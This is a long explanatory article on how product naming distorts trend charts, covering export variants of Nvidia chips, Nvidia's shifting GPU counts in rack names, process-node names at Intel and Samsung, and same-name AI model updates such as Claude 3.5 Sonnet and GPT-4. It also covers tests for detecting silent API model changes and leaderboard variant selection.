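| H800 80 GB | 989 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The A100 figures come from Nvidia, and the A800 figures come from Lenovo Press's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs (withdrawn product)*. All the chips in the table are SXM versions, which mount directly on a server board.

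On a chart of FLOP/s, the A800 matches the A100 in every number format. The H800 matches the H100 at 16 bits but not at 64, because Nvidia also cut its 64-bit speed. Both variants have slower links between chips than the originals, which makes them worse for training one model across thousands of GPUs, since the chips must constantly exchange results. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and changed how it divided the work among them to make up for the slower links.

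The H20 has about 15% of the H100's 16-bit FLOP/s and less than half that of the A100 from 2020. Its score of 2,368 (148 × 16) is just below 2,400, where one band of the later controls begins. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" with the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. On a chart of memory, however, the H20 is an improvement on the H100.

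All of these export chips appear in the full list of Del Sozzo and colleagues. The A800 arrived more than two years after the A100, by which time their 16-bit trend would predict a chip about three times as fast. Including the A800 therefore makes growth look slower, and including the H20 does so even more. Both chips should be in a chart of what Chinese customers could buy, but not in one of what Nvidia could build, because the law limited their speed.

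Published specifications for the A800 also conflict. Lenovo lists 8,192 processors for the A800, while Nvidia's datasheet for a later workstation version, the A800 40GB Active, lists 6,912. If the chip runs at the A100's clock of 1.41 GHz, only the smaller number fits the 32-bit peak of 19.5 TFLOP/s that both companies report. Nvidia's datasheet also lists a Tensor Core peak of 623.8 TFLOP/s. This is twice the usual 312 because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that works only when at least half the numbers in a matrix are zero in a fixed pattern.

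### Epoch AI's current dataset

Nvidia's datasheet lists four versions of the A100, with 40 or 80 GB of memory on two types of board. TweakTown lists three versions of the A800, and the workstation card brings the total to eight products, all with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's current hardware dataset names such variations separately, so it could give all eight their own rows, which is nearly the opposite of Epoch AI's practice in 2022.

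Epoch AI uses the dataset to record what hardware each AI model was trained on, and separate rows help it distinguish 40 GB cards from 80 GB ones. But a trend line fitted through every row gives more weight to the chips that Nvidia sold in the most versions.

The entry criteria may add to that weight. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a chip qualifies if someone used it to train a notable model or if it is clearly made for machine learning. Belonging to the same family as other machine learning hardware counts as evidence of the latter, so including one chip can help qualify its variants. The dataset had just over 100 chips when Epoch AI introduced it in October 2024 and now has more than 180.

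Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) takes Epoch AI's data, adjusts the prices for inflation and charts 32-bit speed per dollar. It includes only GPUs that developers used to train models with over a billion parameters, or that manufacturers designed for machine learning. This filter removes many gaming cards, but two versions of an A100 can both pass it.

Adding a new measure to a dataset can also change whether two rows are duplicates. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2024) records that in October 2026 Epoch added an estimate of each chip's capacity to run AI models on long inputs. The estimate combines reading the input, which depends mainly on computing speed, with writing the answer, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The 80 GB version of the A100 SXM has about 30% more memory bandwidth than the 40 GB one, so it could warrant a separate point on a chart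 of this estimate, though not on a chart of FLOP/s.

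## Names that contain a number: Nvidia racks and chip manufacturing processes

Some product names include a number that looks like a measurement. An analyst may read the 72 in "NVL72" as a count of GPUs, or the 7 in "7 nm" as a length, and use it directly in a calculation. If the seller changes what the number refers to, the trend can shift even though each product appears only once in the dataset.

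### 72 packages or 144 dies

Nvidia sells many of its data-centre GPUs in racks, cabinets in which fast NVLink connections let the GPUs work almost as one. The number after "NVL" is the GPU count, but "GPU" can now mean either a package or a die. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package holds one or more dies and goes onto a circuit board. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each package has two dies, so the GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 packages and 144 dies.

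In March 2025, Nvidia changed how it counts GPUs. "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong," chief executive Jensen Huang said at the company's GTC conference, according to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. From then on, Nvidia would count each die as a GPU, though it would not rename Blackwell. NVIDIA's *GTC 2025* (2025) accordingly called the next rack the Vera Rubin NVL 144 and gave its release date as the second half of 2026.

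Less than ten months later, Nvidia went back to its old way of counting GPUs. In a press release of 5 January 2026, it called the rack the Vera Rubin NVL72 and described it as having 72 Rubin GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) confirmed that this was the former NVL144 and that each package still had two dies.

Nvidia then reused the name NVL144 for a different product. In 2025 it had also announced a rack for Rubin Ultra, a later GPU with four dies per package. CRN's *10 Big Nvidia GTC 2025 Announcements* (2025) gave the rack's name as NVL576 and its speed as 15 exaFLOP/s, or 15,000 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s). By March 2026, The Decoder was using the name NVL144 for a Rubin Ultra rack with the same speed. NVL576 had by then become the name of a system spread over several racks, according to SemiAnalysis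 (2026).

| Name | Announced | Packages | Dies | 4-bit PFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | Before 2025 | 72 | 144 | 720 dense, 1,440 sparse |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 | 72 | 144 | 3,600 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 72 | 144 | 2,520 dense, 3,600 sparse |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | March 2025 | 144 | 576 | 15,000 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | March 2026 | 144 | 576 | 15,000 |

The dense and sparse speeds come from Nvidia's current specifications for its GB200 and Vera Rubin racks. Unlike the dense speeds, the sparse speeds apply only with a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic.

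### Two growth rates from the same racks

Suppose an analyst in 2025 calculated the growth in speed per GPU using the GPU counts in the rack names. The Blackwell rack's 720 dense PFLOP/s divided by 72 is 10 PFLOP/s per GPU, and the Rubin rack's 2,520 divided by 144 is 17.5, so speed per GPU appears to have grown by a factor of 1.75.

Dividing each rack's total by its number of packages gives 10 and 35, and dividing by its number of dies gives 5 and 17.5. The ratio is 3.5 either way, so an analyst can use either count as long as it is the same for both racks. The error comes from dividing one rack's total by packages and the other's by dies.

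Huang's roadmap has a new product line every two years. A factor of 3.5 over two years is growth of 87% a year, or a doubling every 1.1 years. A factor of 1.75 is growth of 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years. Six more years of growth would give a 43-fold gain at the first rate and a gain of just over fivefold at the second.

An analyst who reads the numbers in the names as GPU counts but ignores speed makes the opposite mistake and concludes that Nvidia doubled the GPUs in a rack. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* warned against this when Nvidia announced the NVL144.

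Reusing the label causes a larger error. The two racks called NVL144 have headline speeds of 3,600 and 15,000 PFLOP/s, so dividing each by 144 makes the later GPU look 4.2 times as fast. It is only about twice as fast per package, mainly because each package has four dies instead of two. The speed per die rises only from 25 to 26 PFLOP/s.

That last comparison supports Huang's argument for counting dies, since a count of dies at least keeps the amount of silicon per unit similar from Blackwell to Rubin Ultra. Huang said the old count confused the naming of the links between GPUs, and that the way Nvidia assembles dies into packages "could change from time to time". Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, told journalists that the return to the old count was "just being consistent with how we've deployed and talked about it for Blackwell".

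In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) mocked the 2025 change as a new rule of "Jensen Math", noting that the new rack had the same basic design and the same 72 packages as the old one. They joked that Nvidia's rival AMD could claim 64 GPUs for a system of eight packages, since each contains eight small compute dies. Die counts are a poor basis for comparing companies' products because dies can differ greatly in size. The reversal also caused confusion. After the January announcement, Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI hardware, wrote that the proper branding was now unclear.

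### Dense, sparse and the number format

Even with a consistent GPU count, the growth rate depends on whether the performance figures are dense or sparse. Nvidia advertised Rubin as five times as fast as Blackwell for running models, based on 50 PFLOP/s per package against 10. But Nvidia's specifications now mark the 50 as sparse, while Blackwell's 10 is dense. The ratio is 3.5 if both figures are dense (35 against 10) and 2.5 if both are sparse (50 against 20).

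Older records may list the sparse figures as dense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* described the rack's 3,600 PFLOP/s as dense, and Patel and colleagues described the 50 PFLOP/s of each package the same way. An analyst who saved those figures in 2025 should replace them with the dense figures, 2,520 PFLOP/s for the rack and 35 PFLOP/s for each package. The sparse figures may still be useful to some buyers, since Nvidia attributes them to a new form of compression in the hardware, but they belong in a separate series.

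The number format matters even more. At 16 bits, Nvidia lists 360 PFLOP/s with sparsity for the Blackwell rack, or about 180 without it. For the Rubin rack, it lists 288 without sparsity. Rubin is therefore 1.6 times as fast, a gain of 26% a year, far below the 62% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed since 2007. Rubin's larger gain at 4 bits partly reflects Nvidia's decision to give more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic.

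The GB300 NVL72, an update to the Blackwell rack, went further in that direction. According to Nvidia, its dense 4-bit speed is 1,080 PFLOP/s, 50% higher than the GB200's. Its 16-bit speed is unchanged, and its 64-bit speed fell from 2,880 TFLOP/s to 100. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia removed many of the 64-bit circuits to make room for 4-bit and 6-bit ones. Both racks have 72 in the name, 72 packages and 144 dies.

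### What "7 nm" once measured

Chip manufacturers name their processes, the sets of techniques they use to make chips, in much the same way. The names contain a number of nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), which was once the length of a transistor's gate. A transistor is a tiny switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. Transistors with shorter gates were smaller, so a lower number meant that more of them fitted on a chip.

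Process names last matched gate lengths in 1997, according to Intel (2021). PCWorld explains that manufacturers replaced the real length with "equivalents" as comparisons began to include other dimensions, such as memory cell size and metal wire spacing. New transistor designs also improved chips without shortening the gate. A process called 7 nm may therefore have no part that is 7 nm long.

The number in a process name could still be a rough guide to transistor density. If every length on a chip shrinks in proportion to that number, area shrinks with its square, so going from 65 nm to 55 nm should multiply density by (65/55)², or 1.40. When Nvidia moved its G92 chip between those two processes in 2008, density rose from 2.3 million transistors per square millimetre to about 3.3 million, a factor of 1.43, which is close to the expected 1.40.

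Process names are a much less reliable guide to transistor density over the longer run. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), and is made on a 3 nm process. If its two main dies cover about 800 square millimetres each, it has at most about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, or 64 times the density of the 55 nm G92. If 55 nm and 3 nm were actual lengths, the density would have increased by a factor of about 340.

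### Intel's 10 nm becomes Intel 7

In July 2021 Intel renamed its upcoming manufacturing processes. It changed 10nm Enhanced SuperFin to Intel 7 and 7nm to Intel 4. AnandTech reported that Alder Lake, a processor using Intel 7, was already in volume production when the name changed.

Intel claimed 10% to 15% more performance per watt for Intel 7 than for its previous process, 10nm SuperFin. The company mentioned area improvements for Intel 4 and Intel 3 but not for Intel 7. Someone who read the names as lengths would expect density to double, since (10/7)² is about 2.04.

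Intel said it wanted to give customers "a more accurate view of process nodes across the industry" (a node is a generation of manufacturing process). It had just begun offering to make chips for other companies, which would compare its processes with those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Density figures give the new name some support. Intel's published density for its 10 nm process was about 101 million transistors per square millimetre, and the usual estimate for TSMC's 7 nm is about 91 million. Overclock3D's *Intel intros a new node naming scheme* also described the two processes as similar in size per transistor.

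Commentators were divided over Intel's new names. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel 2021 Process Technology Update* (2021) accepted that they better reflected how Intel compared with other manufacturers, but doubted that a change was necessary. ServeTheHome (2021) saw "Intel 7" as an attempt to line up with TSMC's 7 nm. TechPowerUp (2021) noted that Intel had carefully left out the unit, and compared the name with the performance ratings that some processor makers once used. Under those ratings, a "PR400" chip was supposed to match a 400 MHz Pentium II, but mostly did not. Intel's naming was already confusing. Cutress (2020), in *What Products Use Intel 10nm?*, counted two or three changes of scheme since the first 10 nm products and found that even Intel's own departments struggled to keep up.

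The new names made Intel's processes easier to compare with other companies' processes but harder to compare with each other. Intel 4 has twice the transistor density of Intel 7, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Intel 4*. The old names for these processes, 7 nm and 10 nm, imply a 2.04-fold increase if density scales with the inverse square of the number, which is close to the reported doubling. The new names imply a 3.06-fold increase.

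### Did Samsung rename 3 nm as 2 nm?

The Samsung case is less certain. In early 2024, ZDNet Korea reported that Samsung was telling customers it would rename its second-generation 3 nm process (SF3) as a 2 nm process. One customer said it had revised a contract to change the name. In *Samsung Foundry renames '3nm' process tech to '2nm,' rewrites contract*, Tom's Hardware took this as a sign that the technology was the same, because a customer can't move a design to a different process without reworking it. According to a translation of the report on SemiWiki, a "2 nm" order from the Japanese company Preferred Networks was really for second-generation 3 nm.

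Samsung declined to comment, but others suggested motives for the new name. Tsai and Wu, in *Samsung reportedly renaming 2nd-gen 3nm process to '2nm' process*, thought it could help Samsung market its manufacturing services, and wrote that the company had renamed its second-generation 7 nm process as 5 nm in 2020. Tom's Hardware suggested that Samsung wanted to simplify its process names and look competitive with Intel, which was about to introduce its own 2 nm-class process. PhoneArena's *Samsung Foundry's misleading process name change puts it ahead of TSMC* objected that a customer might expect the newest process and get an older one.

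Samsung ended up selling both a 3 nm and a 2 nm process, which does not fit a simple rename, although the contracts may well have changed as ZDNet Korea reported. *Samsung Foundry Update* (Shilov, 2024) reported that by May 2024 Samsung was again listing SF3 and SF2 as separate processes. TechInsights' *Samsung SF3 (2nd Gen 3nm GAA) Process* identified SF3 in a Samsung processor for wearable devices, and TechInsights' *Samsung Exynos 2600 (2nm SF2) Process Analysis* (2026) examined a later phone processor made on SF2.

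SF2 and SF3 are close, however. When Samsung announced its production plans for SF2, it gave the gains over SF3 as 12% in performance, 25% in power efficiency and 5% in area. By late 2025, with SF2 in production, the gains had fallen to 5% in performance and 8% in power efficiency, while the area saving was still 5% (TrendForce, 2025). PC Gamer's *Samsung's next-gen 2nm node is in mass production* called the improvements "not exactly mind blowing". The smaller gains might mean that Samsung had moved the 2 nm name to a process nearer SF3, though manufacturers also miss early targets for ordinary reasons.

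SF2 fits the same circuit into 5% less area than SF3, so its density is 1/0.95, or about 1.05 times, as high. If the numbers in the names were lengths, it would be (3/2)², or 2.25 times, as high. SF2 is better described as a minor variant of SF3 than as a relabelled product, at least on a chart of density.

| Change of process | Density gain if the numbers were lengths | Reported density gain |
|---|---|---|
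| 65 nm to 55 nm (G92) | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| Intel 10nm SuperFin to Intel 7 | 2.04 | None claimed |
| Intel 7 to Intel 4 | 3.06 | 2 |
| Samsung SF4 to SF3 | 1.78 | 1.27 |
| Samsung SF3 to SF2 | 2.25 | 1.05 |

The figure for SF4 to SF3 comes from the 21% smaller logic area that Shilov reported. The reported gains for Samsung's last two steps multiply to a density increase of about 1.33 times, whereas density would quadruple if 4, 3 and 2 were lengths.

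### Plotting a physical quantity

An analyst can avoid these problems by not plotting the number in the name. For manufacturing processes, the obvious replacement is transistors per square millimetre. The analyst still has to choose between the density a manufacturer quotes for a process and the density of a finished chip, which depends on what the chip contains. Patel and colleagues expected Rubin's move to a 3 nm process to shrink its logic circuits considerably but its on-chip memory hardly at all, so a chip with a lot of memory would gain less density. A chart of performance per watt would also show improvements like Intel 7's, which don't appear in density figures.

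For GPUs, the chart should use FLOP/s in one number format, either all dense or all sparse, divided by a unit whose definition stays the same across generations. The choice of unit still affects the result. Nvidia's H100, from the 2022 Hopper generation, has one die and a dense 16-bit speed of 0.989 PFLOP/s. A Rubin package has two dies and reaches 4 PFLOP/s. Over four years, speed therefore grew by a factor of 4.0 per package (42% a year) but only 2.0 per die (19% a year).

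Speed per watt doesn't depend on what counts as a GPU, so renaming the rack again would not change it. In his 2025 keynote, Huang gave a figure of 45,000 Hopper dies for a 100-megawatt data centre, which comes to about 0.45 TFLOP/s per watt at 16 bits. Nvidia now lists 40,000 Rubin packages for a site of the same size, which gives 1.6 TFLOP/s per watt, an increase by a factor of 3.6, or 38% a year. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia may not have allowed for cooling and other equipment in the same way both times.

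## Different models under the same name: GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Some updates to an AI model improve it as much as a new product would, even though the name stays the same. An analyst who has found one chip under six names may decide to plot only one point per name, but for AI models this can leave real progress off the chart.

The table gives Epoch AI's ECI values, as of 1 September 2026, for five names that each covered more than one version.

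| Name | Version | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 121.9 | 116.0–124.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 129.1 | 124.1–130.7 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129.4 | 125.0–131.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | 122.6–129.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 | 128.5–133.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | None (fixed) |
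| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 134.3 | 129.9–138.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 147.5–151.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |

### Which changes exceed the margin of error

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only model in the table whose intervals don't overlap. It gained 5.9 points in under four months, and the only change to its name in Epoch AI's list was a date, 0813, at the end.

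Gemini 1.5 Pro's two intervals overlap by less than a point, which doesn't make its gain doubtful, because the real gain would be zero only if the May score were well below the model's true ability and the September score well above it. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error for the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. May's upper margin is 2.2 points and September's lower margin is 4.2, which gives √(2.2² + 4.2²), or about 4.7. The gain of 5.5 points is larger than that. GPT-4's fall of 4.3 points is within its margin of 5.9, calculated the same way.

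Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a borderline case. The ECI scale fixes the June version's score at 130, so the interval for the October version effectively gives the range of the change between them, from a loss of about 0.1 points to a gain of 8.7. The three versions of GPT-4o differ by only 0.6 points, far less than the margin of error, so counting them as one product would lose almost no information.

The choice matters more for the other names. Epoch AI separately tracks models that answer without a long reasoning stage. If an analyst keeps only the first version of each name, no model in this group beats June's Claude 3.5 Sonnet until Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December 2024. Progress appears to stop for almost six months and then jump by 5.2 points. The full list has two steps in between, the September version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

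### The Claude that users called 3.6

Anthropic released the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, at the same price and speed as the first. According to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), the second model scored 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, up from 33.4% for the first. On TAU-bench, which tests how well a model uses software tools, the score rose from 62.6% to 69.2% on retail tasks and from 36.0% to 46.0% on airline tasks.

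Those are the developer's own figures, but other tests also show gains, though uneven ones. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* lists an increase from 28% to 41% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, but only from 54% to 55% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. METR's time horizon for the model rose from 11.4 minutes to 20.5, a factor of 1.8. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a new model released four months after the first should have a horizon 1.9 times as long, so the update was about as large as the trend predicted for a new product. The same Epoch AI page, which uses later results than the table above, puts the October version at 133 rather than 134.3.

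The shared name also confuses comparisons with other models. Anthropic announced the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same day and reported a score of 40.6% for it on SWE-bench Verified, which falls between the scores of the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet models.

On release day, Reece (2024) was amused that the upgraded model was "still called 3.5, not 3.6", and users began calling it 3.6. When news leaked in February 2025 that the next version would be 3.7, Kellogg (2025) joked that Anthropic had to skip 3.6 because it had botched the naming. Anthropic confirmed the new number in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*. It later adopted the nickname too, referring to "Claude Sonnet 3.6" in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025).

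Other Anthropic documents still group both versions under Claude Sonnet 3.5. A program that matches names could therefore merge two different models and list the October model twice, once as 3.5 and once as 3.6.

### October's score on June's date

A common way to clean a list is to group its rows by name and keep the earliest date and highest score in each group. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this pairs the October version's score of 134.3 with the June version's release date, which places the point 124 days too early on the chart.

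The table shows how this affects the rate of progress between neighbouring frontier models, in ECI points per year. It covers only models without a long reasoning stage.

| Step | Correct dates | October's score dated June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 11.5 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) to Gemini 1.5 Pro (September) | 10.2 | No step |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 20.9 | No step |
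| Last frontier model to Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) | 6.4 | 1.8 |

The first row follows from GPT-4o's score of 128.8 on 13 May, 38 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. A rise of 1.2 points in 38 days is 11.5 points a year. Using the October score makes the rise 5.5 points over the same 38 days, or 52.7 points a year.

The misdated point also removes Gemini 1.5 Pro from the frontier. The model's September score of 132.7 beat every earlier model of its kind, but it is below the misdated point's 134.3. The next frontier model is then Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored only 0.9 points higher and came 174 days later.

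The error doesn't change the total gain from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is 6.4 points in 212 days, or about 11 points a year. But it makes the chart show a sudden burst followed by a plateau, so a forecaster looking for changes in the rate of progress would see an acceleration and a slowdown in 2024 that didn't happen.

Epoch AI's rule of matching both name and release day prevents this error.

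### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known dispute about a same-name update concerned GPT-4. By the summer of 2023, many users believed it had become worse since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), released that July, compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on maths problems, sensitive questions, programming and visual puzzles.

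The maths test consisted of 500 questions about whether a number was prime, with instructions to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. Asked about 17,077, which is prime, the March version of GPT-4 worked through several steps and answered correctly, but the June version answered only "No".

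The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 test numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, and left out numbers with small factors that a model might spot easily. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, while the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In most cases, the four versions did not check possible divisors, even when they listed them.

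A test with equal numbers of primes and composites would have shown that the apparent loss of ability was a change in how GPT-4 tended to answer. Suppose the March version called 97.6% of numbers prime, whether or not they were. It would get 97.6% of the primes right and 2.4% of the composites, for an average of 50%, the same as random guessing. The June version, calling only 2.4% of numbers prime, would also average 50%.

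Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities, which it gains mainly in its long initial training, from its behaviour, which developers change cheaply and often through further training. They agreed that the behaviour had changed and that such a change could break software built on the model.

Chen and colleagues submitted each model's output unedited to the automatic judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and the share of GPT-4's answers it accepted fell from 52% to 10%. In the example they gave, the two versions wrote nearly identical code, but the June version added formatting marks around it that stopped it from running. A programmer could delete the marks in seconds, but an automatic system that ran the output as is would fail.

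On the visual puzzles, both models improved by about 2 percentage points, and more than 90% of the answers stayed the same. The June version of GPT-4 was far worse, slightly better or about the same, depending on the test. On the ECI, which uses many benchmarks, the June version scores 4.3 points below the March version, a difference within the margin of error. It remains unclear whether GPT-4 lost any real ability between March and June.

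### Dated identifiers and moving aliases

Programs send requests to these models through an application programming interface (API), and each request includes a model identifier. Some identifiers, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", refer to a single snapshot. Others are aliases, which the model's developer can later point at a different snapshot. An analyst who records only an alias may not know which model produced a score.

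According to a copy of Google's release notes in Apidog's *Google Gemini API*, Google released version 002 of Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2024 and pointed the alias "gemini-1.5-pro-latest" to it the same day. Someone who used that alias to run half a benchmark before that date and half after it would have mixed two models. Google Cloud still offers aliases that switch automatically to the newest stable version.

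An alias doesn't always point to the newest snapshot, though. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed "gpt-4o" as pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released a newer one that November. The same list had "gpt-4" pointing to the June 2023 snapshot.

The "gpt-4" alias could seriously distort a trend. If an analyst benchmarked "gpt-4" while it pointed to the June snapshot, but dated the result to GPT-4's launch in March 2023, the trend would start at 121.9 instead of 126.2. Progress from that launch to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 464 days later, would then appear to be 6.4 points a year instead of 3.0.

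Some Anthropic identifiers without a date are aliases, while others refer to one fixed snapshot. Up to the 4.5 generation, Anthropic put dates in its identifiers and offered shorter aliases, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", which pointed to the most recent snapshot of that model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, identifiers from the 4.6 generation on have no date, but each refers to one fixed snapshot. Unlike "claude-sonnet-4-5", "claude-sonnet-4-6" therefore cannot switch to a newer snapshot.

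Anthropic also warns that a fixed snapshot may behave slightly differently over time. The company doesn't change the model itself, but it can change the systems around it, such as the safety filters and the software that picks each word of the answer.

Some models have no fixed public version. OpenAI recommends using snapshots for consistent behaviour, but the only snapshot it lists for "chat-latest", its identifier for the model in ChatGPT, is "chat-latest" itself. OpenAI pointed the identifier to a new snapshot on 24 November 2026 and said it would keep updating "chat-latest". In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, a user asked for dated versions of an earlier identifier, "gpt-5-chat-latest", so that other researchers could reproduce published results.

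A dataset can also omit updates released under the same name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, about three weeks after its release. Epoch AI's September table has only one entry for that model, dated 5 May. If any of the tests used for that entry's score ran after 28 May, they may have measured the updated version.

It may be too late to correct an old record by retesting the model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, and requests to retired models fail. If a record gives a score without a date, outside researchers may no longer be able to tell which version it belongs to.

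### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

An outside researcher can check whether a model has changed, without relying on its identifier, by sending the same prompts to the API and to a reference. The reference may be the original model running on the researcher's own computers or the same API at an earlier date. Models choose their words partly at random, so the two sets of answers will differ even if nothing has changed. The test therefore assumes that both sets come from the same probability distribution, which is the null hypothesis, and rejects this only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

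Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. They asked each model to continue the passages, limited each answer to 50 tokens, and collected an average of ten answers per passage. To compare two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated

D = S(P, P) + S(Q, Q) − 2 S(P, Q)

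Here P is the reference, Q is the API, and S is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. If the model hasn't changed, answers from P and Q resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and D is close to zero. The test rejects the null hypothesis if D is larger than 95% of the values that chance would produce.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. In simulations, the median power was 77.4% against models that had watermarks in their output or stored their numbers less precisely to save money. The test nearly always detected a swap to an entirely different model. The exceptions were pairs from the Llama family, where power fell to about 75% in some cases. Same-name updates may also be harder to detect, because the old and new versions are usually closely related.

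Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each. The test flagged 11 of them. With a 5% false alarm rate, chance alone would explain only one or two.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that needs only one token of output. The researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely first tokens. Because these numbers vary slightly between identical requests, they averaged them over several. They took the absolute difference between the old and new averages for each token, then averaged those differences over all tokens. To judge whether this average difference was too large to be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the old and new responses together and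 recalculated it.

They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models, some with just one extra training step. They summarised the results as the probability that an altered model gets a higher test result than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Model Equality Testing probably did worse here than in its original study because many of these changes were much smaller.

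Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year with the new method and $146 with the old one. The savings made it practical to monitor 189 services for more than four months. Chauvin and colleagues found nine likely changes in the 14 services from the provider Fireworks, or about two per service per year. But an hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year for each service, so continuous monitoring needs a much stricter threshold. The method also works only if the API reveals token probabilities. Just 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a website that connects users to many providers, did so.

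An alarm from any of these tests shows that the output has changed, but not whether the model has improved. The cause may be new software or hardware rather than a new model. The three GPT-4o snapshots might well fail such a test when compared with each other, even though their ECI scores are almost equal. After an alarm, an analyst should therefore rerun the benchmarks before adding a point to the trend.

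Some providers may also try to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. The null hypothesis is that the service behaves exactly like the advertised model. The tester uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic so that the provider can't recognise the test and respond with the real model. The test requires full access to the advertised model, so outsiders can't use it for closed models such as GPT-4.

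*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a stricter null hypothesis, that the model's weights (its internal numbers) are exactly the same as before. The tester still sees only the output. Researchers can compare the weights directly if the developer publishes them.

Model Equality Testing has since helped to check resellers that claim to offer access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports results for three resellers on four benchmarks. The answers that one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed detectably from those of OpenAI's own service on a maths benchmark and a science benchmark. The paper cautions that a reseller can pass without serving the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

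## Many variants on one leaderboard: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

A developer may test dozens of versions of a model before deciding which to release. If it can choose which results to publish, the score on a chart may come from a version that did well by chance or one that was never released to the public. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating that a different version had earned on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

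### From votes to ratings

University researchers launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By June 2026 visitors had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

If Arena ranked models by their share of wins, a model could rise just by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports rankings. It gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

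1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

A computer then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes together. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, give the conversion from strengths to ratings as

rating = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β

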